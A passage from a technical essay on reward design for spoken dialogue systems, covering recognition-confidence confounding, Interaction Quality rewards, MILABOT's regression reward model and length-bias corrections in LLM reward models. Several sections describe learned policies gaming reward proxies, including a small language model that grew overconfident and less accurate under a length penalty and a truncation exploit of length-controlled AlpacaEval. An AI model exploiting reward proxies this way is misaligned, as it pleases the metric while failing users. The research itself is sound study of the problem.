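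Like MILABOT, ELVIS used recognition confidence in a fixed rule that asked users to try again when the score was low, but did not give the score to the learner. Walker left it out to reduce the amount of training data needed, since dropping this and other variables cut the number of possible situations from 110,592 to 18. But the reward still depended heavily on recognition, so the learner favoured choices that made recognition easier. Withholding confidence from a policy does not prevent this if the reward still includes recognition.

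Six new users then tried the learned policy in 18 conversations. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training conversations, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Better recognition does not explain the rise, because the average recognition score was 0.81 in the test and 0.82 in training. But there were only six new users, and they may have been easier to please than the users in training.

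### How far easier recognition explains the result

Walker's training data show how the two kinds of initiative differed:

| Average per conversation | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Users who believed they had completed the task | 87% | 80% |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Utterances rejected | 4% | 8% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 |

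These figures can be used to estimate how much each measure contributed to system initiative's predicted lead. Completion is a yes-or-no measure averaging 0.85, so its standard deviation is √(0.85 × 0.15), or about 0.36, and it contributes 0.27 × 0.07 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.05. Walker does not give the standard deviation of the recognition score, but for a score between 0 and 1 averaging 0.82 it can be at most √(0.82 × 0.18), or about 0.38. Recognition therefore contributes at least 0.54 × 0.16 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.22, more than four times as much as completion. Interruptions were about equally common in both versions, and the equation's positive weight on rejections favours mixed initiative, so most of the predicted lead comes from recognition.

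The first ELVIS experiment gives an even clearer answer. Walker, Hindle and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, randomly assigned 12 people to one version or the other and had each complete three tasks. Only two measures predicted satisfaction:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.63\,\text{MRS} - 0.32\,\text{UserTurns}$$

System initiative scored 0.214 and mixed initiative −0.213. System initiative took more turns (21.9 against 15.3), which lowered its score, so its whole lead came from better recognition (0.90 against 0.72). If recognition had been equal, mixed initiative would have scored higher. Users' actual satisfaction, summed over all the questions, did not differ significantly between the versions.

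Recognition was also likely to get a large weight because one question on the questionnaire was whether ELVIS had understood what the user said. In the first experiment, answers to this question differed sharply between the versions even though total satisfaction did not.

System initiative was still a reasonable choice for ELVIS with the recogniser it had, because easier recognition benefited users. The experiments offer little evidence that system initiative would satisfy users more if recognition were perfect. They do not prove that mixed initiative would either, because a perfect recogniser might also change how long conversations last and how many tasks users complete.

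The result also depended on the users being beginners. In the first experiment, the recognition score for mixed initiative rose from 0.69 on the first task to 0.80 on the third, as people learned what they could say. Predicted performance rose from −0.27 to 0.125. Walker and colleagues thought mixed initiative would probably overtake system initiative with more practice.

### Interaction Quality as a reward

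Interaction Quality relies on expert raters instead of the user questionnaires that PARADISE needs. *Quality-adaptive Spoken Dialogue Initiative Selection And Implications On Reward Modelling* (Ultes, Kraus and colleagues, 2015) describes how three raters scored 200 calls to Let's Go, a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. Following written guidelines, they rated the quality of the call so far from 1 to 5 at each of the 4,885 turns (a turn is something the system says plus the user's answer). The final label was the median of the three scores. The raters agreed moderately well, with a $\kappa$ of 0.54.

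A statistical model then learned to predict these scores from 16 inputs. Ten came directly from the recogniser: whether it had produced a usable result, its confidence score, and averages and counts of these over the last three turns or the whole call. The other six described the conversation, including its length and whether the system had just repeated a question, which often happens because recognition failed. No input indicated whether the caller had received the right information.

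Some evidence suggested that such a score would make a good reward. Ultes and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated calls with each of five hand-written policies, and the policies with higher estimated quality also completed more calls (a correlation of 0.96). However, five policies is a small sample, and the share of completed calls that ended with the right information hardly differed between policies.

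In 2017, Ultes and colleagues used the estimated score to train policies. For a conversation with $T$ turns and a final score of $iq$, the reward was

$$R_{IQ} = -T + 5(iq - 1).$$

The satisfaction reward subtracts one point per turn, and one extra point of quality makes up for five turns. It was compared with a common reward based on task success, which also subtracts one point per turn but adds 20 if the user gets the right information.

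Two successful conversations from the experiment with real users show how the satisfaction reward differs from the reward for task success. In one, the system greeted the caller twice and asked about the price range three times, although the caller had first asked for somewhere expensive. The conversation took seven turns and had an estimated quality of 1, so its reward was −7 + 5 × 0 = −7. The other took six turns and had an estimated quality of 4, so its reward was −6 + 5 × 3 = 9. Their rewards for task success would have been 13 and 14.

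The quality reward penalises the repetitive conversation much more, but it would do so whether the repetition came from poor policy choices or repeated recognition failures. The estimator had the information to distinguish badly recognised calls from well-recognised ones, but the reward did not correct for that difference. A policy could also raise the reward by getting users to say things that were recognised with high confidence.

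### Higher quality scores, fewer successes

Ultes and colleagues tested the two rewards on simulated users who were looking for hotels, restaurants or electronic goods. The simulator gave the system the wrong meaning at a set rate, the semantic error rate, to imitate a recogniser's mistakes. For each task and each rate, they trained policies on 1,000 conversations, tested them on another 100, and averaged the results of three runs. These are the results for hotels in Cambridge:

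| Semantic error rate | Task success: success reward | Task success: quality reward | Estimated quality: success reward | Estimated quality: quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 2.13 | 2.72 |

Without recognition errors, the quality reward raised estimated quality with almost no loss in task success. At a 15% error rate, it clearly raised estimated quality, but task success was 13 percentage points lower. At 30%, the difference in task success was smaller and not statistically significant.

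Conversations at 15% lasted an average of 7.27 turns with the success reward and 6.53 with the quality reward, which lets us calculate how each policy would score on both rewards. The quality-trained policy would score higher on the quality reward (4.52 to 1.18), and the success-trained policy would score higher on the success reward (8.53 to 6.67). The choice between them therefore depends on which reward is closer to what users want.

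Cambridge hotels was one of the worse cases for the quality reward. The quality reward produced higher estimated quality than the success reward in all 18 combinations of six tasks and three error rates. Task success differed significantly in only four of them, all in favour of the success reward, and three of those four involved recognition errors. Ultes and colleagues suggest that recognition errors limit how high satisfaction can be. A conversation full of misunderstandings gets a low quality score even when it succeeds, so the policy gains little reward by persisting. They propose combining satisfaction and success in one reward.

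The gains in quality are also less impressive than they look, because the same estimator was used to supply the reward and to score the finished policies. If it overrates conversations in which the recogniser is confident, a policy trained on its scores will learn to produce such conversations, and the estimator will overrate them again in the test. Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained to raise these scores was expected to do so. Only a measure not used in training, such as user ratings, can show whether people would be more satisfied.

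### Real users and a better estimator

In a further experiment, Ultes and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to telephone a system that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. After each call, users said whether they had found what they were looking for and rated their satisfaction on a six-point scale. The researchers trained two policies with each of three rewards: task success, estimated quality, and the users' own satisfaction ratings.

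All three rewards led to similar success rates. Users seemed slightly more satisfied with policies trained on the quality reward than with those trained on the success reward, and training directly on user ratings also worked well. This is better evidence for the quality reward than the simulated scores are, but the results are running averages over 120 calls during training, without significance tests. Ultes and colleagues did not compare how well the recogniser worked for the different policies, so the gain in satisfaction could have come from better choices by the policy or from speech that was easier to recognise.

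Ultes (2019), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced the estimator with a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards. The network received five measurements per turn, two of them from the recogniser, and learned how earlier turns affected the score.

Ultes also found that the usual test overstated estimators' accuracy. Researchers had split the bus calls by turn, so an estimator could be trained on some turns of a call and tested on others from the same call. When Ultes kept each call whole, the older estimator's accuracy, averaged over the five possible scores, fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Guessing would give 0.20. The BiLSTM reached 0.54, and 94% of its scores were within one point of the experts' label.

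Ultes then repeated the simulations under somewhat different conditions. For Cambridge hotels at a 15% error rate, the older quality reward no longer had any advantage over the success reward. Estimated quality was 2.88, against 2.90 with the success reward, and task success was still lower, at 89% against 96%. The BiLSTM reward reached 93% success, but by the BiLSTM's own estimate it did not improve quality either (3.14, the same as with the success reward). Averaged over the study's five tasks at the same error rate, the BiLSTM reward raised estimated quality from 3.02 to 3.20, with 91% task success against 92% for the success reward.

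The same estimator again both trained the policy and measured its improvement in quality. Ultes had two estimators and could have used each to grade the policy trained with the other, although both had learned from the same 200 calls and might share mistakes. The study had no human users, and Ultes thought a new estimator was unlikely to change the earlier findings with people. A later journal article, *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021), presents simulations alongside a comparison of policies trained with real users.

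### Estimators that use only text

Many commercial recognisers return little more than a transcript, and typed conversations involve no recogniser. For these reasons, *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) introduced an estimator that used only the words of the system and the caller. The estimator was a neural network, trained on expert scores for the same bus line, that summarised each turn and then processed the sequence of summaries.

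This estimator predicted the scores slightly better than the BiLSTM. Its average accuracy was 0.55 against 0.54, and its agreement with the experts, measured by a version of $\kappa$, was 0.74 against 0.65. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the recogniser's measurements, because Rojas-Barahona also used a different kind of network and 400 annotated calls, whereas the BiLSTM's figures came from the earlier study with 200. Still, it shows that an estimator can do about as well without those measurements.

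The estimator may still have responded to recognition errors. The calls contained many misunderstandings, confirmations and repetitions, which leave traces in the text. If a system asks for the departure stop three times in a row, an estimator can learn that such calls get low scores without receiving the recogniser's confidence scores. The expert scores it learned to predict also reflected what the raters thought of those misunderstandings.

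Rojas-Barahona then trained policies with the text-only reward. In a simulated bus-information task with six constraints, such as the origin and the time of travel, 97% of conversations succeeded, compared with 81% with the success reward. In a simpler version with four constraints, both rewards reached 99%. But the simulated users' words contained no recognition errors, because the available simulator could only corrupt the meaning of an utterance and the estimator needed its wording. The experiment therefore does not show how these policies would handle recognition errors, or whether they would handle them better than policies trained with the recogniser's measurements.

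The text-only reward also transferred poorly to another task. When Rojas-Barahona used it to train a policy for Cambridge restaurants, only 44% of conversations succeeded, compared with 99% with the success reward. An estimator that relies on bus-travel vocabulary gets little useful information from conversations about food. Confidence scores and counts of rejected utterances mean much the same in both settings, so developers have a practical reason to include them in a reward, even though they also make the reward depend on the recogniser's performance.

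## Fitting a reward that does not blame responses for recognition errors

A reward model fitted without recognition confidence, like MILABOT's, can underrate replies that the system tends to use when recognition is bad. Developers can reduce this bias by including confidence when they fit the model, then setting confidence to the same value for every reply they score.

### MILABOT's reward model

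Serban and colleagues used linear regression for their reward model. They had 4,340 rated conversations and set aside a quarter for testing. With so little data, they limited the model to 23 summary features. Nine describe the reply: the probabilities of the five Mechanical Turk labels, whether the reply takes priority, whether it contains only very common words, and two measures of its length. The other 14 describe the user's last utterance and how long the conversation has lasted.

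On the test conversations, the model's mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for predicting the average rating every time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19. Serban and colleagues attributed this weak result to the shortage of data and the many influences on a rating besides the replies, such as recognition errors, the user's mood, and whether several people were taking turns to talk. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the rating of an otherwise excellent conversation.

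Two of the 23 features may carry some of the same information as recognition confidence. One is the length of the user's last utterance, since a recogniser that misses words produces a shorter transcript. The other is a confusion flag, which is on when the utterance has fewer than three words and includes one like "what" or "stupid". Users may well say "what?" when the system has misheard them and given an irrelevant answer. Both signals are weak, because some users speak briefly by choice, and a bad reply can confuse users even when the transcript is perfect.

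In a linear model, the 14 features that describe the user and the conversation add the same amount to every candidate reply's score at a given turn, so they cannot change which candidate scores highest. They can still make the weights on the other nine features more accurate by accounting for differences in ratings that are unrelated to the reply.

The team used the reward model to train two policies. For Supervised Learned Reward, they trained the scoring network to approximate the reward model's prediction for each recorded reply, so errors in the reward model also affected the policy. For Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward, they used the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, except that a reply got zero if the user's next utterance had negative sentiment. They assumed that such a reply must have been highly inappropriate. But the user may have been angry about a speech-recognition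 error, and zero is below the lowest possible rating. Improving the reward model would not fix this, because the rule overrides its prediction.

The team left out conversations without a rating and acknowledged that this introduced a significant bias, because people who gave no rating had probably found the system poor or lacking in features they expected. If bad recognition drove many of these people away, the remaining ratings understate how much recognition matters.

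### How leaving out recognition quality biases the fit

The bias has a simple formula. Let $x$ be 1 when the system uses a fallback reply, such as "I don't have an answer for this", and 0 when it says anything else. Let $q$ be 1 when recognition is good and 0 when it is bad. Suppose that the rating is

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma q + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the fallback itself, $\gamma$ is what good recognition adds, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either. A developer who leaves out $q$ and fits a line to $x$ alone gets the slope

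$$\frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\text{var}(x)} = \frac{\beta\,\text{var}(x) + \gamma\,\text{cov}(x,q)}{\text{var}(x)} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\text{cov}(x,q)}{\text{var}(x)}.$$

The last term is omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if recognition has no effect on ratings or is uncorrelated with the choice of reply.

For example, suppose that recognition is bad in 30% of turns and that good recognition raises the rating from 2.5 to 3.5. The fallback has no effect on ratings at all, but the system uses it in 50% of badly recognised turns and only 10% of well-recognised ones. In 1,000 turns, the numbers would be:

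| | Fallback | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with bad recognition | 150 | 150 |
| Turns with good recognition | 70 | 630 |
| Share with good recognition | 32% | 81% |
| Average rating | 2.82 | 3.31 |

A reward model fitted without $q$ would therefore score the fallback 0.49 stars lower than other replies. The formula gives the same answer. The covariance is −0.084 and the variance of $x$ is 0.172, so the slope is 0 + 1.0 × (−0.084 ÷ 0.172) = −0.49. Even if the fallback raised ratings by 0.3 stars, the model would still score it 0.19 stars below other replies, and a policy trained on the model would learn to avoid it.

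The size of this bias depends on how much the recorded system's use of the fallback differed between turns with good and bad recognition. If it had used the fallback equally often in both, the covariance would be zero and the model would score the fallback correctly.

Hiding recognition confidence from the policy reduces the influence of recognition errors, but this does not work for the reward model. The errors still affect the ratings, and without the confidence information their effect is harder to separate from the effect of the replies.

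The effect on MILABOT is uncertain but can be roughly estimated. The ratings had a standard deviation of about one star, and the team's preliminary study found a correlation of 0.05 to 0.09 between confidence and ratings. If 30% of turns were badly recognised, ratings for well and badly recognised turns would differ by 0.11 to 0.20 stars. With the habits in the example, the fallback would then score 0.05 to 0.10 stars too low. That is not small compared with the variation in the reward model's predictions. A reduction in squared error from 0.99 to 0.96 implies that they had a standard deviation of about √0.03, or 0.17 stars. The true bias could also be larger, since confidence is a poor measure of recognition quality.

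### A hidden cause in a robot's reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a much more severe case of the same problem in simulated robots. They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to decide which of two recorded attempts was better, and fitted a reward model to these preferences. In one task, where a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, the resulting policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received all the information that the true reward depended on, but only 4.0% of the time when information about the food was withheld. Without that information, the reward model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some on arm movements that were irrelevant to the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food.

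A policy trained directly on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it also lacked information about the food. So a policy can sometimes succeed without an input that its reward model needs. This supports withholding recognition confidence from a dialogue policy while still using it to fit the reward.

But adding inputs can also do harm. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the reward model's inputs included the speed of its joints. Joint speed had no effect on the true reward, but it happened to correlate with success in the training data. The resulting policy spun the arm and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the results. Recognition confidence is a better candidate because it measures something that affects ratings, but the experiment suggests that adding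 every measurement a recogniser provides would be risky.

Accuracy on test data did not reliably reveal either problem. The reward model that made the arm spin chose the better of two attempts 96.6% of the time. MILABOT's developers would have had similar difficulty judging from prediction error whether to include recognition confidence. Its correlation of 0.09 with ratings explains less than 1% of their variation, so adding it would probably have lowered the squared error by less than 0.01. A developer who picks features by test error might discard confidence, even though it could change which replies the model scores highest.

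### Fitting with confidence, then fixing it

To adjust for recognition, a developer adds the confidence score $c$ to the regression:

$$g = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma c$$

The regression now compares fallback replies with other replies at similar levels of confidence. In the example, both kinds of reply average 2.5 stars in bad turns and 3.5 in good ones, so if confidence measured recognition perfectly, the regression would correctly estimate the fallback's effect as zero.

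When scoring replies with the model, the developer replaces the recorded confidence with a fixed value, such as 0.95, for every turn. In the simple model above, this does not change how candidates within a turn rank, because they all follow the same utterance and so have the same confidence. But it does change the total reward for a conversation. A policy can no longer raise that total just by making speech easier to recognise, as it could in the ELVIS experiments.

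The value at which confidence is fixed also matters if a reply's effect depends on how well recognition is working. Suppose asking the user to repeat themselves lowers the rating by 0.3 stars when recognition is good and raises it by 0.5 when it is bad. To capture this, the developer has to let the reply's effect vary with confidence, for instance by adding the product of $x$ and $c$ to the regression. Fixing confidence at a high value then gives the request a score of about −0.3, which is appropriate if the developer wants to know about satisfaction under perfect recognition.

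A developer who cares about the present recogniser could instead average over the levels of confidence in the records. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends this kind of average for rewards in general:

$$r(a) = \sum_z r(a,z)\,P(z)$$

$r(a,z)$ is the predicted reward for reply $a$ when the confounder has the value $z$, and $P(z)$ is how common that value is. In the example, 70% of turns are good and 30% are bad, so the request to repeat would score 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.06. Fokoué argues for using causal methods in AI but does not test the formula on a reward model.

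*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In the case study, users with different objectives write different types of prompt and prefer different answers, so the objective is a confounder. The simplest reward model in the study receives the user's objective as an extra input. The researchers then examine its predictions for prompts that no longer depend on the objective.

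### What the adjustment assumes

Adjusting for confidence relies on the strong assumption that confidence and the model's other inputs together account for everything that affects both the choice of reply and the rating. A group of friends taking turns to talk may confuse the recogniser, but they may also ask more unusual questions, get more fallback replies, and be harder to please. Adjusting for confidence would then remove only part of the association between fallbacks and low ratings.

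The records also have to include each kind of reply at both high and low confidence. MILABOT's records don't, because its fixed rule left no ordinary replies below the confidence threshold to compare with its requests to repeat. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extending the trend from higher confidence, and nothing in the data can confirm that the trend continues below the threshold.

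The confidence score for the utterance that the system is answering exists before the reply, so the reply cannot have affected it. But the average confidence for the whole conversation also reflects later errors that the reply may have caused, so adjusting for that average would remove some of the reply's own effect. A developer interested only in perfect recognition might want to remove those later errors, but separating them out requires further assumptions about what causes them.

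Finally, the equation has to match how the rating actually varies with confidence. A drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 may hardly matter, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 ruins the conversation. Fokoué describes double machine learning, which allows more complicated relationships. One model predicts the rating from confidence and the other inputs, and a second predicts how likely the system was to use the fallback. A regression then estimates how the first model's prediction errors vary with the second's. In the example, the second model would predict 50% for bad turns and 10% for good ones. The first model's errors would be only noise, so the fallback's estimated effect would again be zero. The method still cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder.

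### Why noisy confidence corrects only part of the bias

The bias that remains after the adjustment depends on the accuracy of the confidence score. Suppose the recogniser reports only "high" or "low", and the report is right in 80% of both good and bad turns, whatever the system says next. Some turns marked "high" are then bad, and the system uses the fallback more often in those turns. Among high-confidence turns, recognition is good in 65% of those with a fallback but in 94% of the rest. The model therefore still scores the fallback too low, by 0.35 stars instead of 0.49.

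| How often the confidence report is right | Estimated effect of the fallback (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | −0.49 |
| 80% | −0.35 |
| 90% | −0.22 |
| 95% | −0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Even an error report that is right 95% of the time leaves about a quarter of the bias. The commercial scores that Kuhn and colleagues tested were far less reliable at identifying errors.

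A second measure of recognition can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) gives conditions for estimating a reward that depends on a hidden state from observable proxies for that state. In a dialogue system, the confidence score and the user's attempts to correct the system might serve as proxies, although users also correct systems that have heard them correctly. MILABOT's developers did not have the audio, but developers who do can more directly pay people to transcribe a sample of conversations, which would show how far to trust the confidence scores.

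### The same correction for answer length

Language-model researchers use a similar correction for the length of answers. Both people and automatic judges tend to prefer long answers, so a model can raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. The problem was especially clear in AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model and estimates how often the model wins.

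Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to these judgements. In simplified notation, the predicted probability that a model wins is

$$\text{logistic}\left(m + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d\right),$$

where $m$ is how good the model is compared with the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d$ is an adjustment for the instruction. The tanh function makes each extra bit of length count for less as the difference grows. Once they had fitted the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate as if the answers had been equally long.

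The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. When the researchers told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be brief or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests the correction brought the scores closer to people's judgements, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

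Controlling for response length uses the same arithmetic as controlling for recognition confidence, but length has a different causal role. A model determines how long its answers are, so length is a mediator, and some of the extra length may be useful content. The confidence score for the user's last utterance comes before the system's reply, so holding it constant discards nothing the reply achieved.

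Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut almost all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression attributed the shortened answers' poor results to their length, and the corrected win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. To limit this, they added a penalty that kept the length effect small unless the data strongly supported a large one, which reduced the inflated rate to 12.2%.

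A similar problem could arise by accident in a dialogue system. If the system gives its worst replies only when recognition confidence is low, a regression may attribute the bad ratings to recognition and penalize the replies too little. Penalizing the effect of confidence would reduce this risk but leave more of the original bias. Records in which the same replies occur at different levels of confidence are a better solution. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for the equivalent variety in length, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where it is missing.

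Another option is to split the data into groups and average the results. Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. The results correlated less well with Chatbot Arena (0.95) than the regression's did, and cutting answers short raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression. Splitting conversations by confidence would be unreliable for the same reason wherever a group contains only a few examples of a reply.

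### Rewards made independent of a nuisance

Some methods try to make the reward independent of an unwanted feature. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave a reward model two outputs, which together predicted which of two answers people would prefer. It trained one output to correlate with answer length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discarded the length output and trained a language model with the other. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

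The reward model was still more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one. It picked the preferred answer in 82.4% of those pairs and in 45.4% of pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. An ordinary reward model did so in 86.8% and 39.3%, respectively. However, eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from models trained with ODIN.

Removing the correlation between reward and recognition quality could also remove a correct penalty. Suppose the fallback reply itself lowers users' ratings by 0.3 stars. Because the fallback is more common when recognition is bad, a correct reward for it would be correlated with recognition quality. A model that considers only whether the reply is a fallback can remove that correlation only by giving the fallback no weight, which treats a reply that users dislike as harmless. A regression that included recognition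 quality would correctly estimate the fallback's effect as −0.3 stars.

The same kind of mistake occurs with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some leading reward models now penalise long answers, and cites earlier work in which corrections for length went too far. Its target is a reward that does not change with length when correctness stays the same. The equivalent for a dialogue system is a reward that does not change with recognition quality when the reply and its effect on the user stay the same.

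Research in 2025 and 2026 extended these methods to other unwanted features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, as well as length, when the reward model scores an answer. Other methods change what the reward model learns.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise text in two parts, one of which had to be independent of a known unwanted feature. They then fitted the reward to that part only. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers in the training data, then varied how often the phrase appeared with the right answer. The method's lowest accuracy across these variations was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a test based on shoe reviews,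 where colour and size were misleading clues to whether a review was positive, the lowest accuracy was 60% for the method and 31% for the ordinary model. These are large improvements, but random guessing scored 49%, so the corrected model was still not very accurate at its worst.

The method assumes that the useful part of the text is independent of the unwanted feature. This is reasonable for a phrase that researchers insert themselves, but less so for recognition quality, which affects the words in the transcript and therefore the system's reply. Ng and colleagues also prove that no measure of the unwanted feature is needed if different irrelevant factors influence different raters, because the factors that all raters share are then the ones that matter. Recognition errors annoy nearly everybody, so this approach would probably keep their effect in the reward.

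Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also split the model's summary of an answer in two, but without specifying which features to ignore. They based the reward on one part and trained the other to contain nothing that could predict the reward. To test the method, they altered the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both equally often. Training on the altered data rather than the original lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the new model's by 1.7.

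These results concern features of the answer's text. However the text is divided, it will not reveal a recognition error that left a fluent transcript. The recogniser's confidence score adds information from outside the text, and a developer who has it can use an ordinary regression.

Whichever method developers choose, they need to test the resulting policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and contained more factual errors. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty had removed one easy way to earn reward, and training led the model to use another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish this outcome from a real improvement, and none of the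 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule it out.

A dialogue policy could respond in the same way to a reward that adjusts for confidence. For example, if users' short answers are associated with high ratings in the records because they are easy to recognise, adjusting for a noisy confidence score will leave some of that association in the reward. The policy may then learn to ask questions that invite short answers. Developers can detect this by checking whether users give shorter answers under the new policy than in the old conversations without giving higher ratings.

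## Choosing what the policy may see

Hiding recognition confidence scores from policies makes comparisons between them fairer, but it may leave users with a worse system. Serban and colleagues suspected that it made MILABOT worse, but they withheld the scores from every policy, so they could not measure the effect. Most evidence on this question comes from telephone systems of the 2000s, whose recognisers made far more mistakes than the best current ones.

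### Turning a confidence score into a decision

Instead of comparing each confidence score with a threshold, a system can keep a probability for each thing the user might want and revise these probabilities after every utterance. Together they form its belief state. Williams and colleagues choose actions from the belief state with a method called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so named because the system never observes the user's goal directly. If the goal stays the same throughout the conversation, the update is

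$$b'(s) = k\,p(h, c \mid s)\,b(s).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the user wants $s$ before the utterance and $b'(s)$ is the probability afterwards. The transcript is $h$, its confidence score is $c$, and $k$ scales the results so that they add up to one. The middle term is how likely a user who wants $s$ is to produce that transcript with that score. To estimate it, Williams and colleagues assume that scores follow one pattern when the transcript is right and another when it is wrong:

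$$p_{\text{right}}(c) = \frac{a\,e^{ac}}{e^{a}-1}, \qquad p_{\text{wrong}}(c) = \frac{a\,e^{a(1-c)}}{e^{a}-1}$$

The constant $a$ controls how informative the scores are. As it approaches zero, the two patterns become identical and the scores become useless. As it grows, right transcripts get scores near 1 and wrong ones get scores near 0. Dividing the first formula by the second gives $e^{a(2c-1)}$, the factor by which a score of $c$ multiplies the odds that the transcript is right. If $a$ is 2, this factor is 3.7 for a score of 0.83 and 0.55 for a score of 0.35.

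These two scores come from the pizza order, in which the recogniser first returned "small" and later, wrongly, "large". Suppose both utterances name a size, the three sizes are equally likely at the start, and the recogniser returns the right size 70% of the time and each wrong size 15% of the time. After the first utterance, "small" has a weight of 0.70 × 3.7 = 2.6 and the other two sizes have 0.15 each, so the probability of "small" is 2.6 ÷ 2.9, or 90%.

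| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using confidence: after "small" (0.83) | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Using confidence: after "large" (0.35) | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Ignoring confidence: after "small" | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Ignoring confidence: after "large" | 45% | 10% | 45% |

A system that ignores confidence ends up rating "small" and "large" as equally likely, while one that uses it still rates "small" as much more likely.

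The system then has to decide whether to go ahead or check. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, work out a rule for this choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the system has understood correctly, $G$ the gain from a correct action, $C$ the cost of a wrong one and $\kappa$ the cost of asking. Acting is worth $pG - (1-p)C$ on average. If asking always settles the matter, it is worth $G - \kappa$. The system should therefore act when

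$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\kappa}{G + C}.$$

If a correct pizza order earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 2 and asking a question loses 1, the threshold is 75%. The system that uses confidence should go ahead and order a small pizza, and the one that ignores it should ask. For an expensive purchase that earns 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong, the threshold rises to 95% and both systems should ask.

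### Confidence in simulated conversations

Williams and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users who wanted a ticket from one of three cities to another. The system earned 10 points for the right ticket and lost 10 for a wrong one, 5 for giving up and 1 for most other turns.

When the recogniser got half of the utterances wrong and its confidence scores were useless, a system that kept only its best guess about the user's goal averaged −3.1 points. Belief tracking raised the average to 0.7, and adding very informative scores ($a$ = 5) raised it to 3.2. Scores that good would let the system tell right transcripts from wrong ones with an error rate of only 8%, much better than the commercial scores that Kuhn and colleagues tested. Confidence scores also helped less at lower error rates, so these figures probably overstate their benefit with a modern recogniser, at least for users it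 understands well.

Williams and colleagues also trained a policy without confidence scores and supplied the scores only to the belief tracker when the policy was running. It did about as well as a policy trained with the scores, which they suggest may be because the conversations were short. They wrote three other policies by hand, calculated how valuable each step would be for each possible user goal, and had the system take the best step given its current beliefs. More informative scores raised the average result of all three, even though none of the policies mentioned confidence.

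A developer who wants to hide confidence from such a system must therefore remove it from the belief tracker. Removing it only from the policy's inputs achieves little, because the probabilities the policy receives already depend on it.

### NJFun and TOOT

Experiments with real users give less clear evidence about the value of confidence. NJFun, an AT&T system from around 2000, helped callers find things to do in New Jersey based on an activity, a place and a time of day. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used it to learn when to ask open questions and when to confirm an answer. The policy received recognition confidence (low, medium or high), how often it had asked for the current detail, and whether there had been trouble with an earlier one.

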